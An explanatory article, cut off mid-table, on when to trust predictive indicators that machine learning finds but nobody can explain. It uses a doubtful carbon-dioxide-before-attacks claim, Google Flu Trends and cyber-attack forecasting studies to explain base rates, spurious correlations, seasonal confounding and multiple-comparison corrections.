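# Unexpected indicators found by machine learning: when to trust a pattern nobody can explain

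## What an unexpected indicator is and how a model comes to use one

An indicator is a measured quantity that a model uses to predict an event, such as temperature in a forecast of violence or a blood test result in a forecast of illness. An unexpected indicator is one that improves the forecast even though experts in the subject had no reason to suggest it. Machine learning finds these indicators because analysts can feed hundreds of measurements into a training program and let it calculate which ones help predict the event. People who use the forecast then have to decide how much to trust an indicator that nobody can explain.

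One example is the claim that satellites recorded higher carbon dioxide levels before insurgent attacks, for reasons that remain unclear. It appears in a blog post, *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2024), about Raven Sentry, a warning system that American intelligence officers in Afghanistan began building in October 2019 and shut down in August 2021. The post gives no figures or source for the claim, and it does not make clear whether the system used carbon dioxide in its forecasts. Nobody appears to have published the measurements. Two other accounts of the system, The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* and EurAsian Times' *‘Raven Sentry’*, describe its inputs without mentioning carbon dioxide. The claim is therefore unsupported and useful only as an illustration. It is easy to think of ways the gas could really precede attacks, and of ways it could match the records yet be worthless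 as a warning.

### How training selects its inputs

Raven Sentry used a neural network, which is a model with a large number of adjustable settings. The Decoder reports that its developers trained the prototype on three databases of past attacks. This is supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to past cases with known outcomes. Each case is a pair. The inputs x might be the temperature, moonlight and traffic in one district on one day, and the outcome y is whether an attack followed. The program applies the model to all the past cases, measures how wrong the forecasts are, shifts the settings in the direction that makes them less wrong, and repeats. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the quantity that the program drives down the name empirical risk:

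empirical risk = (1/n) × the sum, over all n past cases, of loss(f(x), y)

Here f(x) is the model's forecast and the loss is a penalty for the gap between forecast and outcome.

Plausibility doesn't affect whether a model uses an input. Suppose a model already makes forecasts, with errors e on past cases, and the program adds an input z, multiplied by a weight it can choose freely. If the loss is squared error, the best weight cuts the remaining error by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between z and e. An input with a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 therefore removes 4% of the error, and only the sign of the weight differs. This reduction doesn't depend on what z measures. Engineers often add a penalty that pushes weak inputs out of the model, but the penalty also depends on how much an input helps, not on whether it makes sense.

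A pattern that people can't make sense of can still hold outside the training data, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took ordinary photographs, picked a wrong label for each, and altered the pixels very slightly until an existing classifier assigned that label. To a person, the results look like unchanged pictures with wrong labels. Yet a new model trained on them reached good accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test pictures. It could only have learned to do this from a pattern in the pixels that people do not see.

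Many signals are coincidences. In a model fitted to 100 past cases, adding a column of random numbers reduces the squared error by about 1% on average, because the column's correlation with the errors is almost never exactly zero. Modellers therefore measure performance on cases they kept out of training, where the random column doesn't help.

Held-out data can hide a model's faults when they come from the same source as the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. The tag is a shortcut, an easy cue that takes the place of the intended signal and fails elsewhere. If the held-out pictures carry the same tag, the classifier still scores well. For this reason Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024),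 in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, separate internal validation, which uses data from the same population, from external validation, which uses data on people from another place, period or setting. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) finds that even models with equal scores on held-out data can behave very differently once in use, with examples from medical imaging, risk prediction from health records and other fields.

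### Warnings, attacks and false alarms

Judging an indicator requires counting cases. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) works through a table of 1,000 cases, which suits attack warnings well if each case is one district on one day.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No warning | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

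The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of attacks that came after a warning, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of warnings that came before an attack, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model got right, is higher than either at 89%, but it is less informative because a rule that never warns would get 90%.

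Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate. Baygin and colleagues take a model that catches 80% of events and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases without an event, and vary only how common the event is. When half of all cases are events, precision is 0.889. When one case in a thousand is an event, it falls to 0.008, or roughly 125 false alarms for every correct warning.

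AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random event case above a random non-event case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the table above, a random attack day carries a warning while a random quiet day does not in 72% of pairs. In another 26% the two days look alike, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.85. It would still be 0.85 at one attack per thousand days, where precision is under 1%. For this reason, some researchers call AUROC misleading for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues disagree because AUROC was never meant to count false alarms, but they add that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful. *Predicting Terrorist Attacks in the United States using Localized News Data* (2022) describes a model that forecasts attacks by state and calendar date. It reached AUROC scores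 above 0.667, which means it ranked the attack day higher in about two pairs out of three.

The only performance figure in circulation for Raven Sentry is an "accuracy" of 70% by October 2020. *Predicting the Unpredictable* explains that when the system gave its highest probability, 80 to 90%, an attack followed 70% of the time. This is the precision of the strongest warnings, and it suggests that the stated probabilities were somewhat too high. None of the three accounts gives the recall or the base rate. A precision of 70% would be a small achievement if attacks hit those districts in 65% of comparable periods anyway, but a very large one if the base rate were 5%. In July 2020 the system warned of an attack in Jalalabad, and the attack came on 2 August. Whether that counts as a hit or as a false alarm followed by a miss depends on the time window, which should have been set beforehand.

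A new indicator also has to predict better than a baseline, a simple predictor such as past attacks plus the calendar. In Afghanistan, that baseline would have been strong. In remarks quoted by EurAsian Times, Colonel Thomas Spahr, who worked on Raven Sentry, said that insurgents had historically attacked on certain days of the year and in certain weather and light, and that the Taliban disliked operating in the cold and rain. He also wrote that some attacks repeated the locations and calendar periods of attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s. Past targets, dates and temperatures would have been enough to predict some attacks without a neural network. The published accounts compare the system with human analysts, whose accuracy was similar, but not with such a baseline.

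### Five explanations for a surprising indicator

Suppose carbon dioxide did rise before attacks in the Afghan records, and a model used the rise as an indicator. There are five possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

1. The gas is a real precursor of attacks, or even a cause. Fighters who assemble drive vehicles and run generators, and engines give off carbon dioxide. *Predicting the Unpredictable* does mention heavier vehicle activity before attacks, though it offers no evidence that the exhaust would register from orbit. In a new country the signal should survive wherever attackers prepare in the same way.

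2. The gas is a proxy: it predicts only because it stands in for a known driver of attacks, such as the season. It will work in a new place if the gas and the driver move together there as they did in Afghanistan, and fail or even reverse if they do not.

3. The match is chance. Among several hundred candidate signals, a few will line up with a few dozen attacks by luck. The signal will then vanish on fresh data from anywhere, including the province where the analysts found it.

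4. The data leak. Leakage means that training or testing used information that would not be available when a real prediction is made. If the analysts used weekly averages of the gas, smoke from an attack on Wednesday would sit inside the number that supposedly forecast it. Performance will collapse at the first live use, at home as much as abroad.

5. The signal is an artefact of recording or of earlier decisions. Satellites may have looked more often at districts that officers already suspected, so that a good reading mostly marks suspicion. Medicine has the same difficulty. *From algorithms to action* points out that models which predict patients' outcomes assume that doctors will go on making the treatment decisions they always made. Such a signal lasts as long as the institution keeps its habits, and another institution with other habits will not see it.

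Chance, leakage and recording habits all produce what statisticians call a spurious correlation, an association that holds in the data at hand but reflects no stable link with the event. The proxy is harder to place, because its link with the event may be stable for decades. Behind a proxy there is often a confounder, a third factor that influences both the indicator and the event. If warm months bring more fighting and also change the level of carbon dioxide, the season is the confounder and the gas is the proxy. (Work on image classifiers, Delzer and Bender's included, often uses "confounder" for the misleading cue itself.)

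Proxies are common in everyday forecasting, where they are mostly harmless. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) divides the inputs in a well-known set of bicycle-hire records into those that act on riders directly, such as temperature, wind and the hour of the day, and those that are proxies or trends, such as month and year. People don't cycle because it is June, but the month still helps predict how many will. The researchers based this division on their knowledge of cycling, not on anything in the records, and no comparable knowledge exists for carbon dioxide before attacks.

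### Whether it predicts, and whether anyone knows why

People who find a strange indicator tend to ask whether it is real, which combines two questions. One is whether the indicator predicts events the model has not seen, and the other is whether anyone knows why it does. Counting how often the predictions are right can answer the first, even if the second is never answered. Whether the indicator causes the events is a narrower question, because changing a cause would change the event. Even if exhaust fumes predicted every attack, removing them from the air over a town would not prevent one.

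In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) argues that statisticians and social scientists often confuse explanation with prediction, and shows that the two goals can favour different models. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts: noise that no model can remove, the square of the bias (how far the model's form departs from the truth), and the variance that comes from estimating the model's settings on limited data. Someone who wants to explain tries to reduce the bias, while a forecaster cares only about the total. The forecaster may therefore do better by leaving out a real but weak cause, because estimating its effect from few cases adds more to the variance than leaving it out adds to the squared bias. This means a model that is wrong about the mechanism can forecast better than the correct one.

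Inputs that don't cause an outcome can still help predict it, even in new settings. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, by Nastl and Hardt, tested this on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained some models only on inputs that almost certainly influence the outcome and others on all available inputs, then tried both on groups or places outside the training data. The models with all the inputs were more accurate in every task, including in the new domains. Adding effects of the outcome also helped. For example, high blood pressure improves predictions of diabetes, though the study classifies it as an effect of diabetes. The number of inputs may explain part of the gap, since the causal list for predicting hospital deaths had only 5 of the 7,491 inputs. But a longer list that included arguable causes, 1,445 of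 them in the hospital task, did not beat the full set either.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where the gap was largest. Many of the non-causal inputs had nearly the same relation to the outcome across domains, while some of the supposed causes did not. They then built an artificial case in which the outcome was linked to one causal input and several non-causal ones, and the sign of the non-causal link could be reversed. The model that used every input predicted better when the link stayed the same, but the model that used only the cause predicted better when the sign was reversed in the test data. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports the same pattern in a simulation of lung cancer. A model with smoking, diet and lung volume did slightly better on data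 like its training data, but a model with only smoking and diet did better on a simulated randomised trial.

The papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt write that their results do not refute the causal theory, and that in their own simulations causal inputs predicted better only after a strong shift. A proxy can predict an event very well as long as whatever links them does not change, and for some uses that is enough. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend clinical risk models on this ground against colleagues who had called non-causal ones futile at best. They reply that such a model is meant to give a patient's probability of an outcome, and that its inputs may or may not be causes.

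Knowing why an indicator works still helps people predict when it will fail. An officer who knew that the carbon dioxide came from idling trucks would expect no warning of fighters arriving on foot. With only the past hit rate to go on, the officer would discover this gap when the system missed an attack.

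## How season and trend can link carbon dioxide to attacks

Carbon dioxide could rise before attacks even without trucks or generators. The gas has increased every year since regular measurements began, and it also rises and falls with the seasons. If attacks also increased from year to year, or came mostly in the warm months, the two records would match even if neither affected the other.

### How the gas gives away the date

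The longest record of direct carbon dioxide measurements comes from Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, where the chemist Charles David Keeling began sampling the air in 1958. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has measured there since 1974. Its *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2026) gives an average of 431.44 parts per million (ppm) for June 2026, up from 429.61 a year earlier. One ppm is one molecule of carbon dioxide per million molecules of dry air. NOAA reports a rise in every year from 1959 to 2024. The smallest rise was 0.31 ppm, in 1964, and the largest was 3.36 ppm, in 2023. Growth averaged 0.86 ppm a year in the 1960s and 2.64 ppm a year from 2015 to 2024.

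Carbon dioxide levels rise and fall each year because plants in the Northern Hemisphere take in the gas as they grow in summer and decay releases it in winter, according to *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, a graph on NOAA's climate website. The level at Mauna Loa is always highest in May. A Macmillan textbook puts the fall from the spring high to the early-autumn low at about 6 ppm, which is more than the gas rises in two years at the recent rate.

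Carbon dioxide also has a very faint weekly cycle. In *A Weekly Cycle in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, Cerveny and Coakley (2002) found that levels at Mauna Loa were on average 0.022 ppm lower on Saturdays and Sundays than on other days. They found no such cycle at the South Pole. They argued, in remarks quoted in FMLink's *NIST report links human activity to rising levels of carbon dioxide* (2002), that natural variability cannot produce a seven-day cycle because the working week is a human invention. That is a good argument for a human cause, but they called their explanation that the gas came from Hawaii and nearby sources speculation.

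Near the ground, carbon dioxide levels also vary with the time of day. *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) shows a week of summer readings from a tall tower in a Wisconsin forest. At sunset the plants stop taking in carbon dioxide, but plants and soil keep releasing it. The night air near the ground hardly mixes with the air above, so the level there rises sharply, then falls again during the day.

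A model can therefore infer roughly when carbon dioxide readings were taken. NOAA's yearly averages from 2014 to 2023 have a correlation of 0.999 with the year. A single reading can be ambiguous because the level passes through the same value as it rises and as it falls, but two readings a month apart show the direction. If a developer leaves the date out of a model to stop it from learning the calendar, adding carbon dioxide restores much of that information.

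The regularity also makes the background level easy to predict. In *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, Betts, Jones and colleagues predict an average of 429.4 ppm for that year, with a margin of 0.6 ppm either way, equal to about three months of growth. The seasonal swing in Afghanistan may differ in size from the one at Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, but the long-term rise is nearly the same everywhere. Yearly growth at Mauna Loa typically differs from the global figure by only about 0.26 ppm.

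### A perfect correlation with no link

Suppose attacks in an invented country grow by 50 a year while carbon dioxide grows by 2.5 ppm.

| Year | Attacks | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Change in attacks | Change in carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 410.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 150 | 412.5 | +50 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 415.0 | +50 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 250 | 417.5 | +50 | +2.5 |

The correlation compares how far each series stands from its own average:

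r = sum of (gas departure × attack departure) / √(sum of squared gas departures × sum of squared attack departures)

The attack counts differ from their average by −75, −25, 25 and 75, and the carbon dioxide levels differ from theirs by −3.75, −1.25, 1.25 and 3.75. This gives r = 625/√(31.25 × 12,500) = 1, a perfect correlation. The invented carbon dioxide levels are close to the real averages for 2018 to 2021, which were 408.72, 411.65, 414.21 and 416.41 ppm (NOAA, 2024). Using the real averages in the table lowers the correlation only to 0.998.

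A model fitted to these four years would predict 20 more attacks for every extra ppm of carbon dioxide. Its forecasts would look impressive for as long as attacks kept growing. Ten years later, with carbon dioxide 25 ppm higher, the model would forecast 750 attacks a year even if the war had ended.

The last two columns list changes instead of levels. Every change in attacks is 50, and every change in carbon dioxide is 2.5. A correlation measures whether two quantities vary together, but neither varies here, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The only evidence of a link in these four years is that both series went up.

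Taking changes in this way is called differencing. To see why it works, write each series as a straight trend plus ups and downs around it:

attacks in year t = a + b·t + u(t)

gas in year t = c + d·t + v(t)

Subtracting the previous year leaves b + u(t) − u(t−1) for the attacks and d + v(t) − v(t−1) for the gas. The constants b and d don't affect the correlation, so it now depends on whether the changes in u and v move together, that is, whether attacks rose unusually fast in the years when the gas did. Real data would allow this test because the growth of the gas varies. It was 1.83 ppm in 2022 and 3.36 ppm in 2023.

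Differencing can make a real but weak link harder to see. If the ups and downs are independent from year to year, subtracting each year's value from the next doubles their variance. One round of differencing may also leave some trend behind. The yearly rise in carbon dioxide has roughly tripled since the 1960s, so even the changes drift upward over several decades.

### Why ordinary significance tests fail

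Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. The usual test estimates how often unrelated series would produce a correlation this large by chance. With 46 years of data, the standard error (the typical size of a chance correlation) is 1/√46, or 0.147. The observed correlation is more than six times that, so the test gives odds of many millions to one against chance.

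Yule still thought the correlation was nonsense, and traced the error to an assumption in the test. The test treats the 46 years as independent, so that a high value in one year doesn't make a high value in the next any more likely. But death rates were above average in all but one year of the first half of the period, and in only five years of the second half. So the record contains far fewer than 46 independent pieces of evidence.

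Yule showed how badly this can mislead with two identical waves, one running a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. In a short stretch, though, each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1. He calculated the correlations for short stretches placed at random along the waves and found that the most frequent values were the furthest from the true value of zero.

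Yule did not accept time as the confounder here, because he could not see time itself as a cause of anything. He considered such a match a fluke that would disappear over a much longer record. This is true of his waves, but a longer record does not always help. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that for some kinds of drifting series the correlation never seems to settle down, even when the series are independent.

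The standard example is a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and tested whether one series in each pair helped explain the other. The test should have raised a false alarm in about 5% of the pairs, but it did so in about three quarters. They calculated that the test's threshold, usually a score of about 2, would have to be 11.2 to keep false alarms at 5%. According to a statistics text from Reed College, the problem gets worse as the series get longer.

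The test wrongly reported a relationship 76% of the time with one unrelated random walk as the input, and 96% of the time with five. When Granger and Newbold used the changes in the same series instead of the levels, the false alarms fell to between 2% and 10%. They also cite a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962, in which two economic inputs appeared to account for 99% of the variation in the levels. For the changes, the same measure was slightly below zero, which means the inputs explained nothing after adjusting for the number of inputs.

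Their warning sign is a model whose errors resemble each other from one period to the next. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which measures this, is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated and near 0 when each error closely resembles the one before. It averaged 0.32 in the tests with one unrelated random walk. An analyst who found a strong link between carbon dioxide and attacks, with a value that low, should not believe the link based on that fit.

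Granger and Newbold found that differencing did not always solve the problem. In one experiment, the changes were related from one step to the next, and the test still raised false alarms about twice as often as it should have. They suggested building models with both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

### When the gas rises a season before the fighting

The seasons can create a more convincing illusion, because carbon dioxide levels can seem to predict later attacks. In a hypothetical country, insurgents avoid the cold, as the Taliban reportedly did, so attacks are rarest in winter and most common in summer. Carbon dioxide follows a simplified version of the seasonal cycle at Mauna Loa, with a high in spring and a low in autumn.

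| Season | Carbon dioxide, compared with the year's average (ppm) | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | 20 |
| Spring | +3 | 50 |
| Summer | 0 | 80 |
| Autumn | −3 | 50 |

The correlation between carbon dioxide and attacks in the same season is exactly zero. But an analyst looking for a warning would compare attacks with earlier carbon dioxide levels. Carbon dioxide is high in spring, before the many attacks of summer, and low in autumn, before the few attacks of winter. With a delay of one season, the correlation is 1. The analyst could truthfully report that carbon dioxide rises before attacks, even though the seasons produce the whole effect.

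To remove the seasonal pattern, the analyst has to compare each season with the same season a year earlier, or subtract the average for that season, which is called deseasonalising. Either method turns every number in this example into zero. Comparing each season with the one before it leaves the pattern in place. As the year moves into spring, summer, autumn and winter, the gas changes by +3, −3, −3 and +3, while attacks change by +30, +30, −30 and −30. With the same delay, these changes also match perfectly.

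Removing season and trend from real data leaves the unusual variation. If one summer brings 95 attacks instead of 80, carbon dioxide could have helped predict the extra 15 only if its level was also unusual the spring before. If the level was 3 ppm above the yearly average, as in every other spring, it could not have helped predict them.

NOAA removes the seasonal cycle from its monthly carbon dioxide figures using an average of seven yearly cycles centred on each month. This suits a historical record, but the average includes readings from later years, which a forecaster would not have, so a forecast must use a seasonal average based only on past readings.

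A seasonal link deserves more trust than a shared trend because the warm season affects both plants and fighting. But carbon dioxide would only be a proxy for the season, so it would add nothing to a forecast that already includes the time of year.

### Comparing the gas with a calendar

The most direct test is to fit two models, one using the month, the year and past attacks, and the other using the same data plus carbon dioxide. The analyst compares their errors on later years not used to fit either model. If the second model does no better, there is no reason to measure the gas.

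This comparison is fair only if the first model describes the season in enough detail. If it distinguishes only summer from winter, adding carbon dioxide can improve the forecast by separating May from July, and the improvement will look like a discovery about carbon dioxide. A model with a separate term for each week of the year would remove most of this advantage, but it needs several years of data.

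Another check is to replace each measurement with the level predicted for that date from earlier years. If the forecasts are just as good, the actual measurements added nothing, and the model was using them as a stand-in for the date.

### What exhaust would look like

If carbon dioxide did pass these tests, a local source, such as engines or the breath of a crowd, would become a serious possibility. Tans and Thoning explain that nearby sources typically cause sharp fluctuations, which mixing and wind smooth out with time and distance. NOAA's procedure on Mauna Loa filters out hours with such fluctuations, but an analyst looking for convoys would want to keep them. The procedure sets aside any hour in which the readings vary too much from minute to minute, or in which the average differs from the previous hour's by 0.25 ppm or more, and it keeps an average of 13.6 hours a day.

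Carbon dioxide could also rise locally before an attack without any vehicles. If insurgents prefer calm nights (weather and moonlight were among Raven Sentry's inputs), the gas will often be high near the ground before an attack because the air is still. A rise caused by vehicles should differ from one caused by still air in where it appears, when, and in what wind.

| Explanation | Place | Timing | Wind |
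|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term rise | Everywhere, including countries at peace | Over years, with nothing special in the days before an attack | Makes no difference |
| Season | Across a whole region | The same weeks every year, whether or not attacks follow | Makes little difference |
| Still nights | Near the ground, especially around plants and soil | After sunset, and gone by day | Needs calm air |
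| Vehicles, generators or crowds | Around the place where fighters gather | Shortly before an attack, in any season | Appears downwind and weakens as the wind picks up |

A rough calculation suggests that a satellite would struggle to detect a convoy's exhaust. The air above one square kilometre, from the ground to space, weighs about 10 million tonnes, and raising its carbon dioxide by 1 ppm takes about 15 tonnes of the gas. If 100 trucks idled for an hour and each gave off 10 kg, they would emit one tonne, enough to raise the average level by about 0.07 ppm with no wind. Tans and Thoning trust their readings only to about 0.2 ppm, even though they recalibrate their instrument every hour. A breeze of 2 metres per second would also carry the exhaust across that kilometre in about eight minutes. Satellites that measure the gas in reflected sunlight can't take readings at night.

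A sensor on the ground would be much more likely to detect the exhaust. Tans and Thoning say that the layer of still air at night may be only tens of metres thick. If the same tonne of exhaust stayed in a layer 50 metres thick over the same square kilometre, it would raise the level by about 11 ppm. A crowd would be harder to detect, because a thousand people breathe out roughly 40 kg of carbon dioxide an hour, enough to raise the level by about half a ppm.

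But a still night also traps carbon dioxide from plants and soil, so a rise at one sensor could come from either a convoy or calm weather. Two sensors, one upwind of the suspected place and one downwind, would work better. Subtracting the upwind reading from the downwind one removes the long-term rise, the seasonal cycle and much of the nightly build-up, just as subtracting one year's readings from the next year's removes a trend. Measuring carbon monoxide would also help, because engines emit far more of it than people exhale.

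Human activity is hard to detect from a distance in carbon dioxide readings. Cerveny and Coakley needed some 25 years of readings to find a weekly cycle, with a difference of 0.022 ppm between weekends and weekdays, whereas a system for predicting attacks would have to pick out a single unusual hour.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a flu forecast that partly tracked the winter season rather than flu itself. It used Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, as reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's figures usually arrive about two weeks late, whereas Google can count searches almost immediately.

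The developers looked through 50 million search terms for those whose popularity best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by chance. Others matched because of the season, such as searches about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter. The developers removed odd terms like these by hand and ended up with 45, which Google never published in full.

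Removing search terms that look irrelevant does not remove the seasonal pattern from those that remain. A search about coughs would look relevant in a flu forecast, but people also get coughs from ordinary winter colds. This weakness became clear in 2009, when the original version of Google Flu Trends completely missed a pandemic caused by a new flu strain, H1N1, outside the normal season. An indicator that tracked flu rather than winter should have risen with the infections. The equivalent test for carbon dioxide would be a wave of attacks at an unusual time of year.

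Google updated the model later in 2009, but its estimates were then too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The political scientist David Lazer, one of its critics, wrote that it overestimated the winter 2012–13 peak by 130%.

The most common explanation was that alarming news coverage that winter made healthy people search for flu. This may have contributed, but it can't account for errors that had begun more than a year earlier. The updated model had also handled earlier flu scares. Critics thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Either change could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments and for how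 to tell flu from a cold did rise and fall with the model's errors. This evidence is suggestive, but outsiders could not check it properly without the list of search terms.

The most damaging comparison was with a simple model that used only the CDC's older figures and the time of year. Google Flu Trends' average error was 56% larger than that model's. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google Flu Trends did. One week's error in Google Flu Trends also helped predict the next, and the size and direction of the errors changed with the time of year. Standard statistical methods could have used these patterns to correct the estimates.

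Defenders of the idea still had a good argument, supported by the critics' own calculations. When the critics combined Google's estimates with the older CDC figures, the time of year and the model's recent errors, the average error was 25% smaller than with the CDC figures and the time of year alone. The searches seem to have contained some information about flu that those two lacked. The critics also thought that searches could be most useful for tracking flu in small areas, where the CDC could not easily produce its own figures.

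## How searching many signals produces chance findings

Even a search through a few hundred signals can turn up chance matches, as the much larger one behind Google Flu Trends did. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, paid for one of these smaller searches through its *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)* programme. The search looked for traces of the planning that precedes cyber attacks, in order to forecast them much earlier than existing methods could.

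### 285 signals and two companies

*Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (Goyal, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) compared 285 signals with attacks on two companies from July 2017 to January 2018. The signals came from public lists of software flaws, trackers of malicious email and software, social media, blogs, and forums on the dark web, which can be reached only with a special browser.

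The companies recorded three types of attack: malicious software on company devices (endpoint malware), employee visits to harmful websites (malicious destinations), and emails carrying harmful links or attachments (malicious emails). *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment* (Deb, Lerman and Ferrara, 2018) gives the monthly counts for what appear to be the same two companies and months.

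| Company and attack type | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, endpoint malware | 15 | 19 | 18 | 6 | 27 | 13 | 1 | 99 |
| A, malicious destination | 4 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| A, malicious email | 26 | 11 | 15 | 11 | 50 | 17 | 40 | 170 |
| B, endpoint malware | 18 | 28 | 31 | 53 | 37 | 35 | 43 | 245 |
| B, malicious destination | 6 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 41 |
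| B, malicious email | 24 | 57 | 179 | 71 | 426 | 51 | 10 | 818 |

Goyal and colleagues started with a baseline model that learned only from past attacks, then added outside signals to see whether the forecasts improved. A signal might come days before an attack, so they looked for each signal's best lag between 0 and 30 days. With a lag of 10 days, for example, they would compare the signal on 1 March with the attacks on 11 March. The baseline stayed best in only 2 of the 12 configurations they tested.

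Some of the successful signals were odd. Flaws in products from Red Hat, a company best known for its version of the Linux operating system, helped predict attacks at a company that used Microsoft products. The blog keywords that worked best were also mostly different at the two companies.

Both results could have a real explanation. Flaws in many companies' software may come to light in the same weeks, which would make the Red Hat count a proxy for flaws in general. The two companies may attract different attackers. But luck would produce the same results. If each company's list were ten keywords drawn at random from 100 useless ones, the two lists would share only one on average.

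A more serious problem is that Goyal and colleagues used the same monthly forecasts to pick the best signals and to report their performance. Suppose all 285 signals are useless, and their scores differ from the baseline's only by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of them would appear to beat the baseline by nearly 0.09. So useless signals could have beaten the baseline in ten of the 12 configurations.

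A fairer test would be to choose the signals by their performance on the July to October forecasts, then report only their performance from November to January. The main text also does not specify whether the researchers set the lags using only the months before each forecast. If they also used later months, the forecasts were partly based on the attacks they were meant to predict.

### How many matches chance produces

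Trying 285 signals at 31 lags gives 8,835 correlations for each series of attacks. Researchers usually judge a single correlation by its p-value, the probability that unrelated data would produce one at least as strong. A correlation passes a 5% test if its p-value is below 0.05. If the 8,835 correlations were independent and none of the signals had any link with the attacks, about 442 would pass anyway. Two companies with three types of attack make six series, which raises the total to about 2,650.

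The seven months contain 215 days, so a correlation passes the 5% test if it is stronger than about 0.13 in either direction. The strongest of 8,835 chance correlations would typically be about 0.27, which could easily convince someone who saw only that one result.

Choosing among 31 lags is enough to make most useless signals look promising. If the lags were independent, the probability that a useless signal fails a 5% significance test at every lag would be 0.95³¹, or about 20%, so about 80% of useless signals would pass at one or more lags.

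In practice the correlations are not independent. If a signal changes slowly, its value 10 days before an attack is close to its value 11 days before, so the two lags tend to pass or fail together. Different signals also resemble each other, because one major software flaw can fill blogs, forums and social media in the same week.

Relationships between the tests don't change the expected number of passes, 442, because averages add up the same way whether or not tests are related. But they make the actual number much less predictable. If all 31 lags of a signal always gave the same result, one useless signal in 20 would pass at every lag and the rest would pass at none. The standard deviation of the total would be about 114, compared with about 21 for independent tests. Luck could then easily produce 600 passes, which would be extremely unlikely if the tests were independent. There would also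 be fewer separate chances of an extreme result, so the strongest chance correlation would typically be about 0.21 instead of 0.27.

A chance finding can also seem to be confirmed by several tests when those tests use overlapping data. Deb and colleagues used three programs to score how positive or negative the posts on 113 hacking forums were, and compared the scores with attacks up to 30 days later. They took low p-values at several consecutive lags as some indication that a signal might be useful. But they had averaged the scores over seven days, so the values for two consecutive days share six days of posts. A chance match at one lag will therefore usually come with chance matches at neighboring lags.

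### Raising the standard of proof

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 8,835 tests, the p-value has to be below 0.05/8,835, or about 0.0000057. With 215 days of data, a signal needs a correlation of about 0.30 to pass. The correction keeps the probability of at least one false alarm to 5% or less, because that probability can't be more than the sum of the probabilities for the separate tests. This limit holds even if the tests are related, but the correction is then stricter than necessary, and a real but modest signal is likely to fail.

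Deb and colleagues do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. With 113 forums, three scores and 31 lags, they could have made up to 10,509 comparisons for each series of attacks, and a Bonferroni correction for that many would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0000048. The lowest p-value they list, 0.000008, narrowly misses that threshold. It is for a forum whose scores matched malicious emails at company B 14 days later. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce a p-value that low in about 8% of searches through one series and about 22% of searches through all three series at that company.

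The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict method in 1995. Instead of trying to avoid even one false alarm, it limits the expected share of false alarms among the signals that pass. To keep that share at 5%, an analyst does the following:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Calculate a limit for each one: its number times 0.05, divided by the total number of tests.
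3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no higher than its limit.
4. Accept that signal and every signal above it in the list.

Suppose an analyst tests ten signals, and five have p-values above 0.05. The other five are as follows.

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
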